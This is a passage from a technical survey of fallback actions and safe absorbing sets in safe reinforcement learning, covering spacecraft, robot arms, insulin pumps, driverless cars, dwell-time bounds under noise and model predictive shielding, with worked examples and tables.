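*Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021) uses such ellipses as "parking orbits". The fallback policy computes a set of suitable ellipses, steers to the nearest point on one of them and then follows it. In the model, the spacecraft can stay there forever without using fuel, but in practice small errors limit the stay. In this example, where an orbit takes 102 minutes, an error of one millimetre per second in ẏ₀ shifts the ellipse by 18 metres per lap. An ellipse that passes 100 metres above and below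 the target extends 200 metres ahead of and behind it, so one end reaches the target after about eleven laps.

In the simulated test, a conventional docking controller, designed to be aggressive, started almost 10 kilometres from the target. It broke the speed limits when unsupervised but kept to them under each of four supervision methods. Two of the methods simulate the fallback policy to decide whether to intervene, but in this test they looked only five seconds ahead. The result therefore shows that the methods enforce speed limits, but it is little evidence of whether the spacecraft would reach a parking orbit in an emergency.

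In *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to fly around a simulated target and view points on its surface. One safety constraint required that, if the thrusters stopped working at that moment, the spacecraft would not hit the target in the next 500 seconds. A safety filter changed the agent's commands as little as possible to satisfy this and other constraints. The table gives the average share of time steps with a violation in tests after training. The agent trained with the filter still had it switched on during these tests.

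| Constraint | Agent without filter | Agent with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Keep clear of the target | 0.144% | 0% |
| Keep clear for 500 seconds without thrust | 0.989% | 0% |
| Any constraint | 4.736% | 0.215% |

The remaining violations concerned speed and temperature limits, which the filter could relax when constraints conflicted. The agent with the filter needed about 46 per cent more thrust to complete the inspection.

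Five hundred seconds is a twelfth of an orbit, and a spacecraft that avoids the target for that long may still hit it later. Dunlap and colleagues partly addressed this risk by rewarding a completed inspection only if the spacecraft could then drift for two days without a collision. *Language-Conditioned Safe Trajectory Generation for Spacecraft Rendezvous* (2025) checks a full orbit of drift around a zone with a 25-metre radius. It also covers engine burns that stop partway, which can leave the spacecraft on an unplanned path.

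Close to the target, where the margin for error is smallest, coasting is no longer enough and the fallback action depends on working hardware. *A Comparative Study of MINLP and MPVC Formulations* (2025) follows a NASA convention for approaches to the International Space Station. Beyond a certain distance, the spacecraft must be safe without any thrust, but within that distance it must be able to avoid a collision using the thrusters that still work after a partial failure. *Safety-Guaranteed Imitation Learning from Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) likewise applies European Space Agency guidelines under which the final approach uses continuous thrust and active safety measures.

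Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, flew a trained controller and its safety filter on drones that imitated the motion of spacecraft. Both worked despite real disturbances. This tests the software outside a simulator, though a drone has to use its rotors even to imitate coasting.

### A robot arm that stops

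For a robot arm that works beside people, the fallback action is to stop and hold still. *Human-Robot Gym* (2023), a set of simulated tasks for people and robots, includes a safety program that works this way, with a stop defined as in ISO 10218-1, the safety standard for industrial robots. At every step, the program takes one step of the agent's intended movement, adds a path that brings the arm to a complete stop, and checks whether the arm could touch anyone along the way. If the check succeeds, the arm makes the intended step. Otherwise it follows the last stopping path that passed the check, so it always has a verified way to stop.

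The check requires knowing how fast the arm can brake and how fast people can move. Suppose the arm needs 0.3 seconds to stop and a person approaches at 1.6 m/s. The person covers about half a metre in that time, so the arm must start braking while the person is at least that far outside its reach.

Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, trained agents with this kind of protection in a simulation that replayed recorded human movements. The arm always stopped before a person came within range. The agents also performed significantly better than unprotected agents, because collisions did not cut their training episodes short.

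Some tasks, such as handing over a tool, require contact. For these, the safety program in *Human-Robot Gym* has a second mode that lets the arm move at full speed until contact is near, then slows it to 5 millimetres per second before it touches the person.

A robot arm can stay still indefinitely once its brakes hold it, but whether this is harmless depends on what it was doing. An arm that has trapped someone's hand against a table should open or back away, and one that holds a hot workpiece over a person should not stay there. The designer has to exclude such states from the safe absorbing set or choose a different fallback action for them.

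### Cooling plants and insulin pumps

An agent that controls the cooling in a data centre must keep temperatures and pressures below set values. It can hand control back to the ordinary controller, much as the gas turbine could return to low load. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, describe this arrangement as common in production systems, where a cautious and less efficient policy takes over when sensor readings approach a limit.

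In the simplest model of heat transfer, the temperature T moves towards a settling value T* at a rate proportional to the distance between them, and never overshoots. If the ordinary controller cools strongly enough for T* to lie below the limit, the plant recovers by itself from any temperature from T* up to the limit. However, cooling water has inertia, so a real plant responds with some delay, and the agent must hand control to the ordinary controller before the temperature reaches the limit. The plant can then stay under that controller for as long as the chillers, pumps and power supply work, but this uses energy.

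Dalal and colleagues simulated an object that had to keep away from walls. They corrected its actions with a model learned from random trials, which prevented all violations during training. They did not test the hand-over on a data centre. In 2018, Google announced that an AI system was directly controlling the cooling in several of its data centres. Its operators could end the AI system's control at any time and return the cooling to its ordinary rules.

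An insulin pump for type 1 diabetes has a fallback action that is safe for a much shorter time. Too much insulin lowers blood sugar to dangerous levels, so many pumps suspend delivery when a sensor reports or predicts a low value. Insulin already under the skin keeps acting for hours, so the pump has to suspend delivery well before blood sugar becomes dangerously low. Suspension is only safe temporarily, because without insulin blood sugar rises and the blood eventually turns acidic. Medtronic's pumps therefore resume delivery after at most two hours.

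### When a stopped machine counts as safe

A person can walk into a stopped robot arm, and a lorry can run into a stopped car. If other people may do anything, neither machine has a safe absorbing set in the strict sense. The pruning procedure for closed sets would delete every action, including standing still, because other people could cause a collision after any of them.

Designers usually respond by changing the definition of failure. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain that practitioners often weaken the requirement to *legal* or *passive* safety, under which an unavoidable collision that others cause does not count against the agent. In robotics, passive safety usually means that the robot is at rest whenever a collision happens. The failure is then contact at a speed above zero, and a robot that has stopped cannot fail until it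 moves again. Legal safety is the corresponding idea for traffic. The car must avoid collisions as long as everyone else obeys the rules of the road, and it does not have to protect itself against a driver who ignores them. (Engineers who plan spacecraft approaches use "passive safety" differently, for a path that avoids a collision without thrust.)

This convention makes proofs possible, but it leaves out some real harm, since a cyclist who hits a stopped robot is injured no matter who was at fault. A stricter version, passive friendly safety, requires the robot to stop early enough for others to avoid it.

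The engineering standard SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, contains a related idea called the *minimal risk condition*. This is a stable, stopped state to which a person or the automated system brings the vehicle when the trip cannot or should not continue. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, limits braking in such a manoeuvre to 4 m/s² and requires hazard lights. From 100 km/h, a car braking at this rate takes seven seconds and 96 metres to stop. Safety also depends on where the car stops. A parking space is a good place to stay, a traffic lane is worse, and a railway crossing is dangerous.

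In the lane-keeping task of Yun and colleagues, the safe absorbing set is a region around driving straight ahead in the middle of the lane at 5 m/s. The car never has to stop, because the simulated lane has no end and no other traffic. On a real road, it would have to leave this set to stop at the next red light.

### Two incidents in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. In its recall report to the US road safety regulator, Cruise explained that the collision software could make a car pull out of traffic after a crash when it should stay where it was. In this case, the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change this behaviour, and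 California had by then suspended its permits for driverless operation.

Under legal safety, the first impact might be excusable, because another driver put the pedestrian in front of the car. The dragging is not excusable under either convention, because the car was moving and nobody else caused it to move. The car had already stopped and could have stayed where it was. It pulled over instead, which is usually safer because a car at the roadside is less likely to cause another crash than a car in a lane. Pulling over was itself a fallback policy, but it was safe only if nobody was under the car, and the car's perception had just failed to establish this. When the safety of a fallback action depends on the situation, the agent has to judge that situation correctly, which is especially hard after a collision.

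In the second incident, on 20 December 2025, a substation fire contributed to a power cut that affected about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and left traffic lights dark. Many Waymo driverless cars stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes, some with their hazard lights on, and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service until the next day. According to the company, its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send remote staff a request for confirmation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the requests came in faster than usual and created a backlog, so some cars waited too long.

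Each waiting car was safe under passive safety, but their number and position caused harm, because a blocked junction delays everyone, including ambulances and fire engines. A designer who considers one car at a time would miss this, because a single stopped car rarely matters and normally gets help soon. The power cut caused many cars to stop and at the same time overloaded the service meant to get them moving again. A fleet's safe absorbing set therefore has to account for how many vehicles may need it at once. Rules for choosing where to stop would help, as would the ability to clear a junction without waiting for an answer.

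### Machines that cannot simply rest

A walking robot has a resting state, which is standing, but it cannot enter it at every moment. If it freezes its joints in mid-stride, it falls over. A simple model treats the robot as a mass at constant height h above the ground, supported at the point p where its foot stands. If x is the horizontal position of the mass, then

ẍ = (g/h)(x − p)

The further the mass is from the foot, the harder gravity pushes it away. From this one can define a point ξ = x + ẋ√(h/g), which robotics researchers call the capture point. It moves according to

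ξ̇ = √(g/h)(ξ − p)

If the robot puts its foot exactly on the capture point, ξ − p is zero, ξ stays where it is, and the mass comes to rest above the foot. If the foot is anywhere else, ξ − p grows exponentially, doubling every 0.21 seconds for a mass 0.9 metres above the ground.

The fallback policy is therefore a sequence of steps. At 0.5 m/s, the capture point lies 15 centimetres ahead of the mass, so one short step is enough. At 1.5 m/s, it lies 45 centimetres ahead, and if the robot cannot reach that far in time, it needs several steps, each of which brings the capture point closer to the foot. The robot is in the recoverable set if some sequence of steps lets it come to a stand without falling. If no such sequence exists, the state is doomed, and the best the robot can do is fall in a way that limits the damage. In a laboratory, an overhead harness can serve the same purpose as the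 safe state.

A fusion plasma is harder to bring to a safe state. In a tokamak, a ring-shaped fusion device, magnetic fields hold a very hot plasma that carries a large electric current, planned to reach 15 million amperes in ITER, the international reactor under construction in France. An empty vessel is safe, and operators can start another pulse afterwards, but getting to that state is dangerous. If control fails while the current is high, the plasma can lose its heat and current within a fraction of a second. Such a disruption puts intense heat and strong mechanical forces on the vessel.

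Operators therefore end a pulse with a ramp-down, gradually reducing the current and heating while adjusting the plasma's shape. The plasma can also become unstable during the ramp-down, so switching off is itself a control task with its own recoverable set. When a disruption is imminent, ITER's protection system is designed to fire fragments of frozen gas into the plasma, which make it radiate its energy more evenly over the walls. This reduces the damage but ends the pulse.

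A plasma has no state in which an agent can wait while it selects an action, so exploration has to happen away from the real device. In work published in 2022, DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a reinforcement learning controller for the Swiss tokamak TCV in a simulator, then ran the finished controller on the real device. The agent could cause any number of disruptions during training because they were only simulated. The safety of the real runs depended on the simulator's accuracy and the tokamak's own protection systems.

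| System | Fallback action | Knowledge required | How the system gets there | What ends the stay | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | Hover | Mass, inertia, motor limits | Brake, back away from walls | Battery | Stop from over 100 km/h with a human pilot; simulated learning agent without violations |
| F-16 | Level half-turn | Turn radius, load limits | Blend the turn into the pilot's commands | Fuel, an opposite boundary | 14 successful flight scenarios with a human pilot |
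| Small fixed-wing drone | Circle | Terrain map, turn radius | Follow a clear path to a circle | Fuel, wind, other aircraft | Proof and simulation for a circling controller |
| Spacecraft | Coast on an ellipse around the target | Equations of relative motion | Steer to the nearest suitable ellipse | Small velocity errors | Simulations of docking and of a learning agent; drones that imitate spacecraft |
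| Robot arm | Stop and hold | Braking ability, speed of people | Follow a verified stopping path | A trapped person, a dangerous load | Simulated learning with recorded human movements |
| Data-centre cooling | Return to the ordinary controller | Heat transfer, plant limits | Hand over before a limit | Failure of plant or power | In use at Google; no exploration test on a real plant |
| Insulin pump | Suspend delivery | Delay in the action of insulin | Suspend on a low or predicted low reading | Rising blood sugar | In routine use, without a learning agent |
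| Car | Stop, if possible off the road | Braking distance, traffic, road layout | Brake or pull over | Other traffic, blocked emergency routes | Failures in San Francisco in 2023 and 2025 |
| Walking robot | Step until it can stand | Capture point, longest step | Take one or more steps | Battery, pushes | Calculation from a simple model |
| Fusion plasma | Ramp down the current | Plasma stability | Reduce current and heating together | Nothing, once the vessel is empty | Controller trained in simulation and run on TCV |

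## Checking how long the agent can stay

Before relying on a fallback action, the designer has to find out how long it keeps the agent in the safe absorbing set, which is called the *dwell time*. For example, a spacecraft that coasts on an ellipse slowly drifts off it. The dwell time can be unlimited if the designer knows the dynamics exactly or knows a bound on the disturbances. If the noise is unbounded, the designer can usually guarantee a given dwell time only with some probability. Even in perfectly calm air, the battery limits how long a quadrotor can hover.

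### Known dynamics

Let f(x) be the state that follows x when the agent takes the fallback action. The agent can stay in a set S forever if f(x) is in S for every x in S. In continuous time, checking the boundary is enough, because a path must cross the boundary to leave S, and it cannot cross if the motion there always points inwards. A controller that acts in steps requires checking the whole set, because the state can jump over the boundary. For example, f(x) = 4x(1 − x) maps the ends of the interval [0, 0.9] to 0 and 0.36, which are both in the interval, but it maps 0.5 to 1, which is outside.

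Such a set has infinitely many points, so the designer needs a function that covers them all. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues, 2023) describes a barrier function h, which is at least 0 inside the set and negative outside. If h(f(x)) ≥ αh(x) for some α between 0 and 1, then after k steps h is at least αᵏ times its starting value, so it never becomes negative and the agent never leaves the set.

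A Lyapunov function L is a quantity that falls along every path. In *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Perkins and Barto (2002) consider a target set T and a function L that is positive everywhere outside T. If every step from outside T either enters T or lowers L by at least Δ, an agent starting in state s reaches T within L(s)/Δ steps, rounded up. If it took longer, L would fall to zero or below outside T, where L is positive. Until the agent reaches T, L never rises above its starting value.

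Perkins and Barto applied this to every action the agent could take, so that it could explore at random without anything overruling it. Their main example is a simulated pendulum that has to swing up from hanging at rest and balance upright. Its angle θ, measured from upright, obeys θ̈ = sin θ + u, where the motor torque u is at most 0.225 in either direction. Such a weak motor can hold the pendulum still only within 13 degrees of vertical, so it has to build up the swing gradually. The pendulum's energy is

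E = 1 + cos θ + ½θ̇²

which is 0 when it hangs at rest and 2 when it stands upright at rest. The energy changes at the rate θ̇u, so a torque in the direction of motion always adds energy and L = 2 − E falls. There is one trap, since the pendulum could come almost to rest where the torque balances gravity and then gain almost nothing. Near those positions, the control law therefore halves the torque. Perkins and Barto prove that each second under this law adds at least a fixed amount of energy. Once E reaches 2, the motor switches off and the pendulum coasts towards upright. The energy never exceeds 2, so the speed never exceeds 2 either.

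They compared four agents, each in 25 runs of 20,000 learning trials, and stopped any trial that reached 900 seconds. The first three agents switched the motor off at E = 2.

| Actions available to the agent | First ten learning trials that succeeded | Average time in those trials | Longest learning trial | Average time in the last 1,000 test trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add energy at full or half strength | 100% | 25.4 s | 34.6 s | 21.0 s |
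| The same, plus constant torque either way | 100% | 35.8 s | 80.9 s | 19.8 s |
| Constant torque either way | 100% | 62.1 s | 171 s | 19.5 s |
| Constant torque, plus a controller that balances near upright | 88.4% | 317 s | Stopped at 900 s | 18.7 s |

Only the agent restricted to adding energy succeeded in every learning and test trial. The second agent had the same two safe actions but could ignore them, and some of its test trials ran out of time. The guarantee holds only if every available action lowers L. However, the restricted agent ended up 12 per cent slower than the least restricted one. A faster policy sometimes pushes against the motion to turn the pendulum round quickly, because torque adds little energy while the pendulum is slow.

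The final balance depends on exact dynamics. To reach the goal, the pendulum's angle and speed together must be within 0.01 of zero, and it misses if the motor switches off with an energy error of just 0.0001. With too little energy, it stops 0.014 radians short and falls back. With too much, it passes over the top. Perkins and Barto added a small braking torque in their simulation to remove such errors. On a real machine, the designer has to allow for these errors in the proof.

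### Disturbances with a known limit

When the next state f(x, w) depends on a disturbance w that can take any value in a set W, S must contain f(x, w) for every x in S and every w in W. This property is called robust invariance. *Certifiable Explicit Model Predictive Control for Spacecraft Rendezvous under Bounded Disturbances* (2026) computes such a set for an approaching spacecraft by moving each constraint inwards by the most that the disturbance can push the state towards it, and repeating this for later steps.

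Suppose a hovering drone's controller removes a tenth of the position error at each step, while gusts add up to 2 centimetres. An error of r becomes at most 0.9r + 2, which is no larger than r only if r is at least 20. The drone stays within 20 centimetres of its position forever, but a gust can push it out of any smaller interval. If there is a wall 15 centimetres away, this controller has no safe absorbing set around that position. For linear systems with several variables, *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions* (2026) gives the corresponding limit as

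c·w̄/(1 − ρ)

where w̄ is the largest disturbance, ρ is the factor by which errors shrink per step, and c ≥ 1 allows for errors that grow at first.

A set can also be too large, because a controller designed around one operating point may fail far away from it. *Implicit Predecessor-Based Region of Attraction Estimation and Robust Invariance Analysis* (Fici and Ducard, 2026) studies a real two-wheeled robot that balances upright. Without disturbances, it proves that a Lyapunov function decreases when the robot is within 0.0272 of the balanced state, measured in a norm that combines position, angle and both speeds. With a voltage disturbance of 0.00000075 volts, about a three-millionth of the controller's limit, the proof covers only distances between 0.0020 and 0.0262. Closer to balance, the disturbance can outweigh the controller's correction, and at exact balance the function is zero, so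 any push raises it.

These numbers depend more on the method of proof than on the robot, because the method uses worst-case inequalities that add up errors that may never occur together. In simulations and hardware tests without this added disturbance, the robot recovered from a much larger region. The fallback action may therefore still work when a check of this kind fails, and the designer may only need a better Lyapunov function.

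One can check whether any fallback action could work by letting the controller choose its best action at every step. *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances* (Trodden, Maestre and Ishii, 2025) uses a sequence of sets that begins with the constraint set, C₀. From each state in Cₖ₊₁, some action keeps the agent in the constraint set now and takes it into Cₖ, whatever the disturbance. Cₖ therefore contains the states from which the agent can stay safe for at least k steps. The sets can only shrink as k increases, and if one of them is empty, no controller can keep the agent safe forever.

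For instance, let x grow by a tenth per step unless the controller counteracts it:

x′ = 1.1x + u + w, with |x| ≤ 1 and |u| ≤ 0.2

The table gives the states that the best controller can hold forever.

| Largest disturbance | States it can hold |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | all, up to \|x\| = 1 |
| 0.12 | up to \|x\| = 0.8 |
| 0.15 | up to \|x\| = 0.5 |
| 0.18 | up to \|x\| = 0.2 |
| 0.19 | none |

Disturbances up to 0.10 don't shrink the set, but above that it shrinks quickly. An unlimited stay can be guaranteed only up to a disturbance of 2/11, or about 0.182. At 0.19, the disturbance is still weaker than the controller's strongest action, yet C₂₆ is empty, so the worst sequence of disturbances can force the agent out within 26 steps, even from the centre. A designer who slightly underestimates the wind could promise an unlimited stay when the true guarantee is 25 steps.

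Looking further ahead can also shrink the usable region. In a drone example, *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) allows for errors that grow by 5 per cent per step, with new errors added at each step. Over a horizon of 30 steps, this reduces the permitted altitude range by about 31 per cent and the permitted velocity range by about 37 per cent. If the controller shrinks errors instead, the allowance for them stays bounded however long the horizon is.

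An endless stay requires planning for the worst case, even if the disturbances are random. In *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) consider independent disturbances from a closed, bounded set in which every neighbourhood has positive probability. They prove that a closed, bounded safe region has at least one starting state from which the system has a positive chance of staying inside forever if and only if the region contains a robustly invariant set.

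Without such a set, every state has some sequence of disturbances that leads out of the region. With continuous dynamics, similar sequences lead out too, and together they have positive probability. Because the region is closed and bounded, there are a number of steps N and a probability p > 0 such that, from every state, the chance of leaving within N steps is at least p, so the system is certain to leave eventually.

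### Noise without a limit

Engineers often model noise as Gaussian, which allows disturbances of any size. Perkins and Barto tested a second pendulum whose angle was subject to Gaussian noise, and they note that no controller can keep it near upright indefinitely. Cosner and colleagues make the same point about bounded sets in general, since a large enough disturbance will eventually push the system out in a single step. Under such noise, the designer can promise only that the agent will stay for a given time with a given probability.

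If the agent escapes with probability p at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of escape within n steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A controller that runs at 50 steps a second takes 180,000 steps an hour, so if p is one in a million, the chance of escape within an hour is about 16 per cent. To keep that chance to 1 per cent, p must be at most 1 − 0.99^(1/180,000), or about 5.6 in a hundred million.

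| Escape probability per step | Within an hour | Within a day | Within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 16% | 98.7% | almost 100% |
| 5.6 in a hundred million | 1% | 21% | almost 100% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.018% | 0.43% | 79% |

Real gusts last longer than a fiftieth of a second, so successive steps are not independent. The chance of escape is still at most n times p, which gives 18 per cent instead of 16 in the first case. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a drone's hourly risk is below 1 per cent would take about 300 hours of hovering without a single escape.

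Roderick and colleagues warn that any fixed risk of escape per step makes escape certain eventually, so the agent can stay forever only if the risk keeps falling. If the risk is 1 per cent in the first hour and halves every hour, the total never exceeds 2 per cent. The risk falls for Perkins and Barto's simulated robot arm because its noise is proportional to the speed of its joints and disappears as the arm comes to rest. They note that a suitable controller has some chance of keeping the arm at its target forever. A hovering drone's risk doesn't fall this way, because the wind keeps blowing when the drone stops.

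An agent that explores for months may return to its safe absorbing set many times. If each one-hour stay has a 1 per cent risk of escape, the chance of at least one escape in a hundred stays is 63 per cent. The designer should set the acceptable risk for the whole training run and divide it among the expected stays.

The probability of escape per step is often unknown, and it changes as the agent moves closer to the edge. Cosner and colleagues give a bound that needs only the average behaviour of a barrier function h. Suppose h never exceeds M, and from every state x the expected value of h after the next step is at least αh(x) + δ, with α between 0 and 1 and δ between 0 and M(1 − α). Then, from a starting state x₀ inside the set, the probability of leaving it within K steps is at most

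1 − (h(x₀)/M) · ((Mα + δ)/M)ᴷ

The proof uses a supermartingale, a random quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its present value. Ville's inequality states that if a non-negative supermartingale starts at W₀, the probability that it ever rises above λ is at most W₀/λ. The quantity M − h is small where the agent is safest and reaches M at the edge of the set. Cosner and colleagues rescale and shift this quantity at each step to make it a supermartingale, then choose λ so that the agent cannot leave the set unless the supermartingale exceeds λ.

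For a small example, let x′ = ax + w, where w has mean zero and variance σ², and let the safe set be |x| ≤ 1. With h = 1 − x², the expected next value of h is

a²h + (1 − a² − σ²)

so M = 1, α = a² and δ = 1 − a² − σ². The bound applies if σ² is at most 1 − a². For an agent that starts at the centre, the chance of escape is at most 1 − (1 − σ²)ᴷ. With σ = 0.01, this is about 1 per cent for 100 steps, but practically 100 per cent for an hour at 50 steps a second.

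With a = 0.9 and Gaussian noise, the true risk is far smaller than the bound. The state's standard deviation settles at about 0.023, so the edge is more than 40 standard deviations away. Cosner and colleagues also found the bound quite conservative in their simulations. But it covers every kind of noise with the same variance, including noise that is almost always zero but pushes x by slightly more than 1 with a probability of just under 1 in 10,000 per step. For that noise, the bound is almost exact, so a designer who knows only the variance of the gusts cannot guarantee much more. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) instead uses Freedman's inequality, which also uses a limit on how far a quantity can jump in one step.

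### Charge, fuel, heat and a patient's condition

A drone's battery runs down even if no gust ever moves the drone. If the state contains only position and speed, the same hover can be safe or end in a crash, depending on the remaining charge. The designer should therefore add the charge b to the state for both the learning agent and the safety check.

Let r be the most charge that one step of hovering can use, and let b_land(s) be the charge needed to land safely from position s, including a reserve. The fallback policy is to hover for another step only if b − r ≥ b_land(s), and otherwise to land. After every step of hovering, the drone still has enough charge to land, so by induction it never runs out in the air. The hover is now a temporary stop, and the drone's lasting safe state is on the ground. The number of steps for which it can hover is

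(b − b_land(s))/r, rounded down

A drone that can hover for 30 minutes on a full battery uses 3.3 per cent of its charge per minute. If landing from 60 metres takes a minute and the reserve is 10 per cent, it must start to land at 13.3 per cent. With half its charge left, it can hover for another 11 minutes. If it is over water and needs 8.3 minutes to fly back to shore at the same power, it must leave at 41 per cent and can hover for only 2.7 minutes. A headwind would shorten this. If the battery gauge can be wrong by 5 percentage points, the designer has to subtract another 1.5 minutes. The same calculation applies to fuel in a circling aircraft, with the distance to the nearest usable runway in place of the distance to shore.

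Heat differs from charge because it can stop rising. Suppose a robot arm holds a load against gravity, and its motor warms towards a settling temperature T* as in the simple model of the cooling plant. If T* is below the motor's limit T_max, heat does not restrict the stay. Otherwise, an arm that starts at temperature T₀ can hold the load for

τ · ln((T* − T₀)/(T* − T_max))

where τ is the time in which the difference from T* shrinks to 37 per cent. With τ = 10 minutes, T* = 140 °C and T_max = 120 °C, the arm can hold the load for 14 minutes if it starts at 60 °C, but only 7 minutes if it starts at 100 °C. The motor temperature therefore belongs in the state. The arm must put the load down while it still has time to do so, and it can use the same fallback action again once the motor has cooled.

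A patient's condition is harder to include because no gauge measures it completely. How long an insulin pump can safely suspend delivery varies between patients and from hour to hour. A designer can estimate this time for the most sensitive plausible patient, or use a timer that does not depend on the estimate, such as Medtronic's two-hour limit. The state should also include the timer, and the agent must not be able to reset it by briefly resuming delivery. Otherwise, it could combine several permitted suspensions into a dangerously long one.

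Noise and resources both limit how long the agent can stay, so the designer has to check both. The drone with half its charge left can hover for 11 minutes, or 33,000 steps. If its chance of leaving the safe set is one in a million per step, the risk over that time is about 3 per cent. If the designer accepts only 1 per cent, the drone has to start landing after 3 minutes and 20 seconds, with most of its usable charge unused.

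## Deciding when the agent must fall back

A fallback action helps only while the agent can still reach the states in which the action works. For example, a drone that starts landing too late runs out of charge on the way down, even if it was hovering safely before. At each step, a *switching rule* therefore determines whether the agent executes the action proposed by the policy in training, called the *learner's policy*, or the fallback policy takes over. The switching rule has to keep the agent safe however badly the learner's policy behaves.

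### Which states count as recoverable

Let C be the constraint set, S₀ the safe absorbing set, and φₜ(x) the state that the agent reaches after time t if it starts in x and follows the fallback policy. In their review of fallback methods, Kim and colleagues define the recoverable set for a horizon T as

R_T = {x : φₜ(x) ∈ C for every t from 0 to T, and φ_T(x) ∈ S₀}

A state still belongs to R_T if the agent reaches S₀ from it before time T, because the fallback policy keeps the agent in S₀ for the remaining time. For the same reason, a longer horizon can add states to R_T but never removes any. When T = 0, the recoverable set is S₀.

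Let V contain every state from which at least one policy avoids failure forever, in other words every state of C that is not doomed. Then

S₀ ⊆ R_T ⊆ V ⊆ C

The agent would have the most freedom if it could use all of V, but computing V is generally intractable (Agrawal and Panagou, 2025, *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper*). Checking whether a state belongs to R_T takes only one simulation of the fallback policy. The drawback is that R_T may exclude states from which the agent could still return under a different policy or with a longer horizon.

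### The basic rule and its proof

Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, turned this test into an algorithm. Let f(x, u) be the state that follows x when the agent takes action u. At each step:

1. The learner's policy proposes an action u in the current state x.
2. The program computes the next state, x′ = f(x, u).
3. It simulates the fallback policy from x′ for up to N steps.
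4. If the simulated path reaches S₀ and stays in C all the way, the agent executes u. Otherwise it takes the fallback policy's action in x.

We can prove by induction that this works. Suppose the agent is in a recoverable state x at time t. If the check succeeds, the agent moves to x′, which the simulation has shown to be recoverable. If the check fails, the agent takes the first step of the fallback path from x. That path reaches S₀ within N steps, so the remaining path from the next state reaches it within N − 1. If the agent was already in S₀, it stays there. In every case the agent is in a recoverable state at time t + 1, and since all recoverable states lie in C, it never fails.

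The argument holds for any learner's policy, even an untrained or random one. It requires that the agent starts in a recoverable state, that the dynamics are deterministic, and that the program has an exact model of them. An agent that has to learn the dynamics needs a margin for error on every simulated path. The computing time grows in proportion to N. If the program runs out of time, it can treat the check as failed, because the fallback action is still safe.

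The second case of the proof fails under random disturbances, because the agent may not follow the path that the program simulated. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (Li and Bastani, 2019) therefore uses a fallback controller that keeps the system inside a tube around the predicted path. The paper estimates the tube's width from sampled paths, so safety is highly probable but not certain.

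Bastani tested the basic rule on a simulated cart that balances a pole while rolling to the right. The pole had to stay within 0.15 radians of upright. The learner's policy had trained in 200-step trials, and it kept the pole up without protection in tests of that length. In 1,000-step tests, nearly all the states that the unprotected policy visited were unsafe, whereas the switching rule prevented every violation. This protection is useful for exploration because a policy that looks safe in familiar conditions can fail when they change. In the short tests, the protected cart travelled less far than the unprotected one. It travelled least when Bastani removed the part of the fallback policy that brings it back from a distance, because it then could not leave the safe absorbing set.

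In the lane-keeping task of Yun and colleagues, model predictive shielding was safe in only 97.8 per cent of 10,000 test episodes, and the worst violation was 0.67 metres. The induction rules out violations if its premises hold, so either the implementation was faulty or a premise was false, possibly the assumption that simulated motion exactly matches actual motion.

### A robot in front of a wall

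Suppose a robot is 1.3 metres from a wall and driving towards it at 2 m/s. It chooses an action every 0.1 seconds and can brake at 2 m/s². The safe absorbing set contains the states in which the robot stands still in front of the wall, and the fallback policy is to brake. From speed v, the robot needs v²/(2 × 2) = v²/4 metres to stop.

| Proposed action | Distance in the next 0.1 s | Speed afterwards | Braking distance | Total |
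|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 0.21 m | 2.2 m/s | 1.21 m | 1.42 m |
| Keep the speed | 0.20 m | 2.0 m/s | 1.00 m | 1.20 m |
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 0.19 m | 1.8 m/s | 0.81 m | 1.00 m |

The robot may keep its speed, because 1.2 metres is less than 1.3. If the learner's policy selects acceleration, the switching rule overrides it and the robot brakes.

Let d be the distance to the wall and call d − v²/4 the spare distance, which is how far from the wall the robot would stop if it braked now. The spare distance starts at 0.3 metres. Driving at constant speed for one step uses 0.1v of it, and braking uses none. After one step at 2 m/s, the robot has 0.1 metres to spare, which is too little for another such step, so it has to brake. After five steps of braking, its speed has fallen to 1 m/s. A step at constant speed now uses only 0.1 metres, so the learner's policy may choose again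 without the robot first coming to a stop. Bastani counts this natural switching back and forth among the method's main features.

The interval between decisions matters too. If the robot could choose an action only every 0.5 seconds, it would need 2 metres of room to keep moving at 2 m/s, so it would have to start braking much earlier.

### Switching later

Model predictive shielding checks only one moment for switching to the fallback, the end of the next step. This makes it unnecessarily strict when the fallback path is temporarily blocked but the learner's own path is clear.

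Kim and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated robot that moves past a round obstacle. The ordinary controller takes the robot past on one side, and the fallback policy leads it to a resting line on the other. Switching to the fallback policy while the robot is beside the obstacle would cause a collision. Continuing would be safe, and so would switching after the robot has passed. Shielding nevertheless turns the robot away before it gets there, because it allows an action only if the fallback policy could safely take over immediately afterwards. A cautious or badly placed fallback path can thus rule out safe behaviour.

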